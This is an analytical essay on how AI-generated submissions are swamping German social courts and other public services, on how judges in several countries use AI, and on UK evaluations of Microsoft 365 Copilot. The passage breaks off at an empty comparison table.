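Germany's social courts are unusually easy to flood with claims. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, said in taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026) that people can sue there without a lawyer, usually pay no court fee, and do not have to pay the other side's costs if they lose. Lawyers are also hard to find, because the work pays badly. Germany has 1,619 lawyers who specialise in social law, against 11,314 in employment law, according to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag (2026). Fuchsloch mentioned a claimant whom 25 lawyers had turned down. She said she could understand why such people upload the decision to a chatbot and ask whether they can challenge it.

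Social courts must investigate the facts themselves, so a judge cannot dismiss a rambling submission written by a chatbot without checking whether it contains a valid point. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Duisburg's evidence that AI caused much of the jump in urgent applications is circumstantial. The rise began in the second half of 2025, many applicants had no lawyer, and judges regularly found invented law and non-existent rulings in the submissions. But the same report mentions a dispute over assistants for children in nurseries, which arose when a regional authority changed its practice and mostly reached the court as urgent applications. Edith Mente, president of Bavaria's higher social court, also blamed an ageing population, economic insecurity and forthcoming changes in the law, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Bayerns Sozialgerichte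 melden starken Anstieg bei Klagen und Eilanträgen*. When members of parliament asked the federal government in 2026 about AI-written submissions in other branches of the courts, it replied that it had no concrete findings about a current increase.

Growth accelerated in 2026, which is a stronger sign that something new is happening. In Lower Saxony, urgent applications rose from 1,495 in the first half of 2025 to 3,083 in the first half of 2026, and ordinary claims rose from 11,685 to 14,120, according to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026). The vice-president of the state's higher social court attributes the rise mainly to AI. In Bavaria, urgent applications more than doubled in the third quarter and the surge reached the appeal court, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Landessozialgerichts-Präsidentin kritisiert Klageflut aufgrund von KI*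 (2026). An ageing population cannot explain a doubling within a year. Economic trouble or a change in benefit law could explain more of it, but people would have had to react very quickly in several states at once.

Mente also describes a vicious circle in which urgent applications delay ordinary claims, and longer delays give claimants more reason to file urgent applications. If she is right, the delay itself causes part of the growth, and that part would continue for a while even if people stopped using chatbots.

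It is unclear how many of the new applicants deserve to win. Hesse's justice minister, Christian Heinz, called the success rate of AI-written urgent applications "extremely low" in taz's *Justizministerkonferenz in Hamburg*, but gave no figure. In Saxony, claimants at least partly won 21.2% of the ordinary claims that courts decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024 and 26.3% in 2022, according to Medienservice Sachsen. These figures omit claims that ended without a ruling, including 5,643 that claimants withdrew and 1,403 that the authorities conceded. Fuchsloch agrees that some people, though clearly not the majority, obtain benefits they would otherwise have lost. She worries more about the rest, who tend to blame the court when it rejects a claim that a chatbot recommended, and then ask the chatbot what to do next.

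### Consultations, property valuations and medical certificates

Most services in the dataset are not courts, and some governments have found quicker ways to reduce the load on them. In Japan, people used AI to write comments on the national energy plan. Officials blocked some submissions by IP address and dismissed responses in batches. This seems to have worked, but a batch may contain an original objection that nobody reads, and blocking an IP address can also block other people who share it.

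The British cases include Money Claims Online, a service for suing over unpaid money, and consultations on local plans, which set out where a council will allow building. AI tools now help analyse the sentiment of large numbers of planning comments. Sentiment analysis makes sense for learning how many people object, but it is less suitable for finding the one resident who points out that the site floods. Taking part has also become very cheap. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimates that having an AI agent write and submit an appeal over a council tax band costs about 12p.

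The Netherlands used a narrower measure. Homeowners there can object to the municipal property valuations that affect their taxes, and firms had made a business of objecting for them. A reform stopped these firms from collecting fees on certain types of requests. This removed a commercial incentive, while owners kept their right to object at no added cost.

Brazil's case is closer to ordinary fraud. Some people applied for temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and the government introduced AI tools to detect the certificates. Charging a fee would have been a poor answer, because honest applicants would have paid it too and the benefit would still have been worth far more to a fraudster than the fee.

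### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues turn these observations into a risk matrix of 13 factors, which separates how likely a service is to be flooded from how badly flooding would affect it. Five factors concern likelihood. Two of them are how capable AI agents are and how many people have access to them. The other three depend on the service: how easily an agent can use its website or forms, how much effort a request has required until now, and how much a successful request is worth.

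Voluntary tax returns illustrate why they consider lucrative services with complicated procedures the most exposed. Someone who expects a refund of 50 euros will not spend a weekend on the forms, but might let an AI agent fill them in. If many taxpayers do this, the tax office will receive a surge of returns that its staff never had to plan for. A small benefit with a one-line form would attract few new applicants, because nearly everyone who wanted it would already have applied. The limit of one return per person per year gives the tax office some protection.

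The remaining factors affect severity. A service copes better if it can check standardised data automatically or confirm an applicant's identity without a phone call. It copes worse if the law requires staff to answer every request in full, if its budget is based on many entitled people never applying, or if each successful request leads to a large payment or a court hearing.

The German social courts match this description closely. They accept free text of any length, charge almost nobody, decide disputes worth a lot to the claimant, and have to examine every case. But the match is weak evidence for the matrix, because Schmitz and colleagues already knew about these courts when they built it. They drew the factors mostly from theory and earlier surges, have not placed their 84 cases in the matrix, and say someone still needs to test whether it predicts anything. A ministry can still use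 the matrix now to decide which services to examine first.

### Four ways to respond

Governments responded explicitly to flooding in 56% of the cases, though often only with guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues sort the possible responses into four groups, two that suppress demand and two that increase capacity.

| Response | Used in the 84 cases | How fast it works | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
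| Add friction, such as fees, rate limits or in-person appointments | 14 | Fast enough to use during a surge | Mainly people who are poor or struggle with digital services |
| Reduce the benefit, for instance by narrowing eligibility or fining failed applicants | No count given | Usually needs legislation | Everyone who relies on the benefit, including people who never used AI |
| Redesign the service, for instance with structured forms or automatic payments | 13, all of them small changes | Years for a large reform | People who cannot pass a new identity check |
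| Use AI in processing | 21, mostly for a single step | Needs preparation, and laws often restrict automated decisions | People whose cases the system misjudges |

In Germany, Jens Blüggel, who heads North Rhine-Westphalia's higher social court, proposed a fee of 15 euros for each urgent application to discourage filings and sent the federal government a draft law, according to HeadTopics' *Klageschwemme mit KI*. Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports that Saxony and Hesse supported a fee when the states' justice ministers met in November 2026. Other ministers objected that it could prevent justified applications, and the question went to a working group.

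The fee is meant to make people reconsider, as Blüggel says, and would raise very little money. Blüggel's courts receive 1,600 urgent applications a month, so a fee of 15 euros each would bring in 288,000 euros a year, compared with the state's 2025 draft budget of 136 million euros for its social courts.

The 15-euro fee may not discourage the right people. If an applicant has a 21% chance of winning, roughly the success rate among decided claims in Saxony, paying the fee is worthwhile whenever more than about 71 euros is at stake (15 divided by 0.21). Most disputes over rent or income support involve more than that, so someone who weighs the odds will still apply. The fee would mainly stop people with tiny disputes, people who apply on impulse, and people who do not have 15 euros to spare. Urgent proceedings exist to protect this last group. The welfare association VdK opposes the fee for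 this reason, and argues in Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026) that the courts need more staff and better technology instead.

A fee also does not limit the length of submissions. Hamburg's justice senator, Anna Gallina, told taz that courts now receive applications of 80 pages where one or two would have been enough. Of the 84 cases in the dataset, 34 involved only greater complexity, which neither fees nor rate limits address directly. Holger Lange of the VdK suggested a page limit, which the European Court of Human Rights already uses. A chatbot can easily keep to a limit, and a person writing without a chatbot only needs to describe what happened. Saxony's justice minister, Constanze Geiert, rejects page limits but wants clearer rules on how submissions are structured, according to *KI-Klagen überlasten Gerichte*, an article on the technology blog ifun.

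NRV (2026), an association of judges, proposes a further redesign, with a simple online route into the social courts and help for applicants. A form could ask for facts that chatbots tend to leave out, namely the decision under challenge, the amount in dispute and the reason for urgency. Baden-Württemberg is developing an AI assistant to structure and summarise long submissions, and plans to test it in selected social courts in 2027. A human must still decide every case, but if the summary omits the one valid point in an 80-page submission, the judge may never see it.

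### Digital identity as a remedy

Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments audit their services for exposure, clarify which responses are legal, and connect the most exposed services to a digital identity system. An office can then confirm online who is making a request and automatically enforce a limit per person, so one activist cannot submit a thousand requests under invented names. The office can also fill in what it already knows about the applicant, which saves them both work. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies greatly.

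*When AI floods government services*, by TNO Vector (part of the Dutch research institute TNO) and Schmitz, goes further and suggests paying some benefits automatically to everyone who qualifies, so that they would not have to apply. Automatic payment works for benefits that depend on facts the state already holds, such as a child's age, and less well for those that depend on a medical judgment.

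Identity checks would do little for the German courts, where the typical applicant seems to be a real person with a single dispute. They can also keep people out. Schmitz and colleagues list identity verification both among the barriers that governments have used to suppress demand and among the tools for redesign. It becomes a barrier if the office offers no other route to people who cannot use it.

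### Will governments cope?

Schmitz and colleagues think that governments will cope. They found mostly moderate strain, less than some past mass-comment campaigns on regulations had caused. Governments' responses so far appeared to work, and if a surge gets worse, governments can make requests harder to submit, which has ended earlier surges. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reported a warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly, but Schmitz and colleagues consider an acute operational collapse unlikely. They are mainly concerned about access. Redesigning services takes years, so a government that has not prepared will introduce fees and close websites, and those shut out again will include people who had made their first request with AI's help.

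The prediction depends on governments being able to add friction, but this could fail. Charging for a welfare application is illegal in many jurisdictions, and fees may not stop a well-funded hostile group. More capable agents will get past some barriers, as agents already have with the picture puzzles that websites use to detect bots. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether the responses in their cases succeeded, so their view that these "appear effective" rests on impressions and precedent.

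The German social courts are the hardest test so far. Blüggel said in November 2026 that the situation had got out of hand and that his courts could no longer provide legal protection for everyone. He was arguing for a fee, and the figures for 2025 do not show a collapse. Duisburg's backlog rose by 4.4% that year, but its ordinary claims took about a month less than in 2024. However, he reports 1,600 urgent applications a month, an average of 200 for each of the state's eight social courts, while Duisburg received an average of 90 a month in 2025. In Lower Saxony, urgent applications doubled in a single year. Even a fee of 15 euros requires a federal law, and the ministers' working group is not due to make its proposals until February 2027.

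## Judges who use AI

Fees and page limits reduce the work that reaches a court. Judges can also use AI to try to get through more of it. Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, has said that courts may need to "fight fire with fire" amid a "huge increase" in claims, according to LBC's *AI is ‘entering the courtroom to stay’*. Using AI this way carries a particular risk for courts, since losing parties accept a judgment partly because they believe a judge has weighed their case.

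### The line in England and Wales

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, to set out how far judges there may go with AI. He calls the approach "cautious but positive". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), the statement has five core principles, the first of which ties any use of AI to the judiciary's duty to protect the integrity of justice and uphold the rule of law.

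Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that, under the working rules, AI must not decide a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. A judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Blocking web access makes it harder for case material to leak, but it also means the judge must check that any judgment the tool cites exists, because the tool cannot look it up online.

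A single steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, will assess the legal, ethical, operational and security issues before any new product or use goes ahead. According to the statement quoted by Legal Cheek, no other body will oversee how the courts develop, test and introduce AI tools. This should prevent each court from buying its own system and discovering the same faults separately. But the group will also receive concerns about tools it has approved, and may be slow to conclude that it made a mistake.

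### What the pilots cover

English judges have tried AI for summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies, document analysis, plain-language writing and administrative work. The judiciary began with uses it considered lower-risk, but some are harder to check than others. A judge can compare a doubtful line of a transcript with the recording, but someone has to read the original documents to find out what a summary has left out.

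Scottish Legal News reports that the Ministry of Justice also plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial. Such a tool can affect people without deciding their cases. If it wrongly marks a case as unready, a defendant in custody may wait longer for trial.

Transcription may be the easiest AI pilot to justify. Victims have had to pay hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for a record of what was said in court. In *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, the Ministry of Justice announced a study of whether its own system, Justice Transcribe, can meet the required accuracy standards while reducing time and cost.

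### Vos and Birss

Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice, whom Birss was due to succeed in November 2026, has gone further than the position statement. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), he said he expects AI to enter every aspect of the work of lawyers and judges and to make justice quicker and cheaper. According to Legal Cheek, he also thinks the public is likely to accept decisions made by AI in time. But EIN reports that he has compared AI to a chain saw, which is useful in the right hands and "super-dangerous" in the wrong ones.

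Vos's prediction about public acceptance could come true even if AI decisions are not good. Someone who has waited two years for a hearing might accept a machine's decision just because it is quick. Private arbitration may test the prediction first. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform, and Lord Pentland, Scotland's most senior judge, can imagine a future in which most civil disputes bypass the courts for something faster and cheaper. But people usually agree to arbitration, whereas defendants have no choice about being in court, so public acceptance of AI in arbitration would not prove that people would accept it in court.

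Birss accepts AI only as an aid to judges. In 2023 he became the first British judge known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT, which he called "jolly useful". He defended this by saying that he took full personal responsibility, already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. This is a good test for a paragraph summarising familiar law, but it does not suit most of the pilots, because a judge who asks for a summary of a large file usually does not yet know what is in it.

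### American judges with less central control

Two American cases from 2025 show what happens when nobody applies Birss's test. In July, the federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew an order after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion misquoted earlier cases, and Wingate's order named parties who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both said the documents had gone out before their usual review was finished. Wingate has since required a second clerk to check each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

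In both cases, AI errors reached a signed order because a junior member of staff used AI and the judge skipped a step. This could happen even if the judge did not trust AI. The lawyers caught the mistakes because they knew the case and had reason to read closely, but a self-represented litigant might not have noticed them.

Other federal judges have used AI openly. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this in a separate opinion, and the question did not determine the outcome. A district judge in Texas told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI on an election case. In a warning reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the appeals court above him quoted Grassley's statement that AI "must not be a substitute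 for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their judgment.

Overley (2026) reports that US judicial officials are close to shelving their project on rules for AI because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI. The best-known proposal, Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, would require machine-generated evidence to pass the reliability test that applies to expert witnesses. It would not regulate judges' own drafting. The federal courts have interim guidance on that from July 2025, which advises against delegating decisions to AI.

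In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin (2026) consider judges' present options unsatisfactory and propose that the judiciary run its own secure environment where judges could test the most capable models. Courts could then find a model's weaknesses before relying on it, without giving confidential files to a public chatbot. The value of this environment would depend on how judges test the models. Judges who try a few prompts and like the prose will learn little about how often a model leaves out something important.

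In August 2026 Judge Sarah Smith, of a state court in Madison County, Illinois, added a statement to her standing order explaining how she uses AI, according to the National Law Review. She mainly uses Westlaw CoCounsel, a legal research product, to research the law, organise complex cases and test a ruling against case law for weaknesses. She does not enter confidential information, and she finds the facts and applies the law to them herself. Smith already required lawyers to disclose some of their uses of AI, and thought it unfair to expect less of herself.

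Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), English judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The parties learn more from Smith's order, but it describes her practice only in general terms, so a lawyer who reads one of her judgments still cannot tell which parts began as AI output.

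### Brazil's caseload

Brazil has had a stronger reason to adopt AI quickly. Its National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, counted about 80 million pending cases at the end of 2024 and more than 39 million new ones that year. Brazil has roughly 18,000 judges, so each has to close about ten cases every working day to stop the backlog growing. Staff prepare much of this work, but a judge still has less than an hour per case on average, even if the judge holds no hearings.

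Brazilian courts have therefore built AI on a scale that English courts have not attempted. A council survey in 2023 found 140 AI projects in 62 courts. At the Supreme Federal Court, a system called Victor sorts appeals by recurring legal question, and a newer system, MARIA, drafts summaries and reports. Sorting suits a country where many people bring almost the same claim against the same agency or bank, because a judge can then apply one precedent to the whole group. A sorting error is harder to notice than a badly written paragraph. If the system puts an unusual claim in the wrong group, the claimant receives a decision that is well reasoned but rests on a precedent that does not apply.

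The council has regulated these tools since 2020 and replaced its rules in March 2025 with Resolution 615. Courts must now classify their systems by risk and monitor the high-risk ones more closely. The resolution bans systems that do not allow human review and systems that use personality traits to predict crime. Judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that they used generative AI, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use for statistics and possible audits. An auditor could use such a log to compare how often higher courts overturn rulings made with and without AI help. Neither Smith's statement nor a judge's signature allows that comparison.

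Rules did not prevent early mistakes. In 2023, the council opened an inquiry into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The resolution guarantees that a person can review an AI output, but it does not give a judge with ten cases a day enough time to do so.

### Giving models and judges the same case

A court considering a larger role for AI needs to know how the AI would decide cases. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment first run with human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn 2016), US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers independently varied whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with a weak precedent, and whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. Each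 judge saw one of the four resulting versions of the case.

Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges concentrated on precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. With 31 judges spread over four versions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent, but the effect of sympathy was large.

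*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the opposite result for 91 students at elite US law schools. Given the same case, the students followed the law and largely ignored sympathy. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They tried to make it act more like a judge, for instance by asking how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. According to the summary in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

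In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested newer models on a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). The judges had 50 minutes to decide which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. Some had to use a fixed rule, roughly "apply the law of the place where the accident happened", and others a flexible standard, roughly "apply the law of the state most closely connected to the accident".

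| Case | Who decided | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | None detectable | Strong |
| War crimes appeal | 91 law students | Strong | Little or none |
| War crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Strong | None |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | Weak at best | None detectable |
| Car accident | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Followed in every version | None |

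The newer models made no errors under either the rule or the standard, though some other models in the study did. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but concede that under a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion the standard allows. Klerman and Spamann published their experiment several years before these models came out, so their training data may have included it. The researchers also supplied the facts, whereas a trial judge often has to establish them first by deciding which of two witnesses to believe.

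### Consistency and judgment

In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that the models' consistency may be a weakness. He noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, experienced judges have learned to recognize when applying a rule strictly produces an injustice.

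The experiments support this less well than they first seem to, because both are clearer evidence of human inconsistency than of wisdom. In the war crimes case, the judges responded to a legally irrelevant portrayal of the defendant and did not admit it. In the car accident case, sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges, but the law also had little effect.

A better reason not to equate judging with consistency is that the law often leaves a choice open. A model that always makes the same choice has settled the question in advance for everyone who comes before it, rather than found the correct answer, and its choice can depend on the supplier. *The AIs Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which researchers asked models a classic question of contract law: should someone break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes up and they can fully compensate the other side?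 In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. If courts relied on such advice, switching suppliers could change the outcome of cases even if the law stayed the same.

A judge who asks a chatbot what the public means by "landscaping" may do no better than by asking one passer-by. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that models agree with one another about the meaning of words much more than people do. But this agreement does not make them a better guide to ordinary usage. The paper discusses a survey by Choi with questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The answers of three models were on average 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points away from the mean human answer, while a typical individual was 21 to 23 points away.

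Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the idea that language models make such rulings more objective. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the related objection that anyone can produce words about a text, but supporters of AI interpretation have not explained what would make those words a legitimate legal interpretation.

Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The judges in the war crimes experiment also gave reasons that left out the factor that had influenced them. Unlike a model, though, a judge belongs to an institution in which others can appeal, criticise and answer back. For a case that could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

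The case for consistency is still serious. Two people whose cases have the same facts have a strong claim to the same result, and a judge's sympathy is likely to favour people whose lawyers present them well. A legislature can change a rule that works badly, but nobody can amend a judge's unspoken preferences. Kieffaber (2026) takes this argument furthest and argues that anyone who values predictability above all should accept an AI judge.

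This reply is convincing for questions with a fixed answer, such as whether a claim arrived before a deadline. Even for these questions, a court could get much of the benefit by letting the judge decide and having a model check the judge's answer and flag any disagreement. Posner and Saran had Claude write the blog summary of their first experiment, and Claude suggested that AI could be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable. When they edited the summary, they added that they doubted there were many such cases.

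The experiments also don't show how a skilled advocate would affect a model's rulings. A model that always gives the same ruling on the same briefs might still be easily swayed by different ones. Real parties choose their arguments, and with an AI judge they could test thousands of versions of a brief on a copy of the model before filing the best one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to study part of this by having models write the arguments for each side and another model act as the judge.

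### What a real check involves

Every set of rules described here depends on a judge reviewing what AI produces, but a signature does not show that the judge did so. This problem arose in Absa Bank v Masina, a South African case from August over a repossessed Mercedes. The borrower said that the bank had not credited some of his payments. ITWeb reports that Judge Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to reconcile his records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment and, after "interrogating" the result, wrote that it was accurate. The borrower lost the car without learning how the judge had checked the figures.

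For review of a draft to count as a check, the judge needs to do at least four things:

- Form a view of the main issues from the parties' own documents before reading the draft. Otherwise the draft supplies both the answer and the framework for judging it.
- Open every cited authority in a reliable database and read the passage in question. Asking a chatbot is no substitute. In another South African case, Judge Bezuidenhout asked ChatGPT about a suspicious citation, and it wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant.
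- Look for what the draft leaves out. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst, told ITWeb that a judge who uses AI to reconcile evidence should check the original records for omissions and for assumptions the system made along the way.
- Keep a record of the material submitted, the output, the model and the checks, as Goldstuck also recommends, so that an appeal court can repeat them.

A judge who only has time to skim the draft has let AI become what Judge Opperman, also in South Africa, calls a "verifier of last instance" rather than an assistant.

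Checks like these can use up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a judge needs ten hours to write a judgment, and a tool reduces this to four. If the draft cites 30 cases that she has not read, and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them adds five hours and the tool saves only one. A judge who writes unaided has usually already read the cases she cites. A summary can save no time at all, because the only complete check for omissions is to read the whole file.

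### What nobody has yet measured

The English pilots examined how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they required, according to the position statement. But the judiciary does not appear to have published figures for hours saved or errors caught. The study of Justice Transcribe had only been announced in April 2026. Judge Smith says AI has made her more efficient and leaves her more time to "actually do the judging", but this is one user's impression. The experiments by Posner and Saran tested whether models followed the law when deciding alone, so they do not show whether a judge using a model works faster or makes fewer mistakes.

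A pilot could test whether the tool saves time by randomly assigning similar cases to judges with and without it, then recording the hours they spend on both drafting and checking. Errors are harder to measure because some go unnoticed. Researchers could plant known mistakes in practice drafts and record how many the judges find. To check summaries, a second judge could read the full file and note any important omissions.

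Such a pilot also has to be large enough to detect uncommon errors. If a tool omits a decisive point in one case out of 50, a trial with 20 cases has a 67% chance of finding no such omission (0.98 to the power of 20). A trial with about 150 cases would reduce that chance to 5%. If Brazil's courts used the tool in all 39 million new cases a year, the same error rate would affect 780,000 people or companies annually.

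## AI assistants in British public offices

Most officials spend far more of their day writing emails, attending meetings and looking for documents than making judgments. Since 2024, British public bodies have given many of them Microsoft 365 Copilot to help with this work. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs that offices already use. When an official asks it a question, it searches the files and messages that the official has permission to open, passes the relevant passages to a language model, and returns a text based on them. Several departments tried it at about the same time and evaluated it in different ways, so their results show how much the estimated time saving depends on the evaluation method.

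### Where the 26 minutes came from

The largest trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Twelve organisations, including the tax authority HMRC, the Home Office and the Welsh Government, gave 20,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. In a statement published by UK Parliament (2025), the government told MPs that the experiment had used "a robust methodology".

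In a survey near the end of the Copilot trial, users estimated how much time the tool saved them each day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. More than a third of users reported saving over half an hour a day, while 17% noticed no clear saving. Nobody timed any work in the trial, and there was no comparison group.

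Only 7,115 people answered, about 36% of those with a licence, and they seem to have been the keener users. Just 2% of them had not used Copilot at all, whereas Microsoft's data showed that around 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not answer had saved nothing, the average saving would drop to about nine minutes. That figure is too low, because many of them did use Copilot, but the average for all licence holders was probably below 26 minutes.

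The question is also hard to answer accurately because users have to imagine how long a task would have taken without Copilot. Those who wanted to keep Copilot had a reason to give generous estimates, since they knew they would lose their licences when the trial ended.

### Minutes saved and work completed

Even an accurately measured saving of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day, would not show that an office gets more done. If caseworkers spent all of that time on cases, an office that decides 100 a week could decide about 106, enough to stop many backlogs from growing, but it would still decide 100 if they spent the time on longer emails or an extra meeting. To find out which happened, someone has to count the finished cases and check that their quality has not fallen. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people used the time, though many said they did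 more strategic work.

Some of the time saved may also become extra work for colleagues. Suppose an official used to spend an hour writing a one-page briefing and now produces four pages in ten minutes. She has saved 50 minutes, but if ten people each need five minutes longer to read it, the office has saved no time. A survey of Copilot users would measure only the time she saved.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, examined the use of its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Licence holders kept a diary for a week in November 2024, noting each task they had used Copilot for, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, covering 1,424 uses.

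In the diaries, people also recorded whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, the department counted the time spent as a loss. For example, someone might spend half an hour generating a picture that she estimates would have taken two hours to draw. If she would never have drawn it without Copilot, the department counted a loss of half an hour instead of a saving of an hour and a half.

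The correction made little difference to drafting documents, where the average saving per task fell from 1.5 hours to 1.3. For data analysis it fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and for presentations from 0.8 to zero. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The method may be too harsh because it treats every additional task as worthless, even though a meeting summary that nobody would have written before can still be useful. But it shows how much of a reported saving can come from work that nobody needed.

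The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. However, productivity was not a main aim of the study, and the department interviewed only six of those colleagues, so the evaluation does not show that Copilot failed to raise output. It also does not contradict the larger trial, since users in both reported saving time and the larger trial did not measure productivity.

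Microsoft's usage data give another reason to doubt that the typical official in this department saved 26 minutes a day. Licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, slightly more than one a day, so each action would have had to save about 23 minutes. Summarising a long meeting might save that much. Writing an email, one of the most common uses, saved 0.2 hours (about 12 minutes), even by the users' own estimates.

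### What happened when someone watched

The department then observed 11 people, six with Copilot and five without, doing short office tasks on fictional material. One pair of tasks was to analyse data in Excel and present the results on a slide, and the other was to compare two reports and summarise the comparison in an email. A second analyst marked the work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

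| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |

Each average comes from two or three people, so one unusually skilled participant could have changed it a lot. The results for summaries are still encouraging, since the Copilot users finished in less than a third of the time and scored higher. On the Excel task they were slower and less accurate, although according to the diaries Copilot saved more than half an hour on data analysis. They made slides faster but with far more mistakes.

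The Department for Business and Trade concluded that bias had only a small effect, because the observations showed similar trends to the diaries. That conclusion is too favourable, since the department itself reported that the results conflicted for two of the four tasks. People who don't notice that an analysis is wrong will honestly record in their diaries that it saved time.

The figures on invented information have the same problem. In the diary study, 22% of respondents said they had seen Copilot present something false or misleading as fact, 43% said they had not, and 11% did not know. These answers count only errors people caught, and some interviewees said they might not review an output thoroughly if they were not going to share it.

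Copilot helped some staff in ways that time savings do not measure. Neurodiverse users were more satisfied than others, and one with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". An official with a hearing disability could relax a little in meetings, and even take a sip of water, because the transcript would contain anything they missed. A department might reasonably pay for licences for these users even if they saved no time.

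### Better comparisons and smaller savings

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, improved on these studies by also surveying people without Copilot. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users of similar grade and business area. It adjusted for differences in age, job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day on eight routine tasks.

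The adjustment corrects only for differences that the survey asked about. Licences were first come, first served, and managers and colleagues often nominated people for them, so users may have been quicker or more motivated in ways the survey missed. The evaluation also lacked measurements from before the trial, and both groups reported their own times.

HMRC allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random to avoid selection bias. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, HMRC adjusted the results for uneven use and for the kind of people who answer surveys, and estimated a saving of 2–3% of the working week, or about 12 minutes a day.

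| Trial | How it estimated the saving | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|
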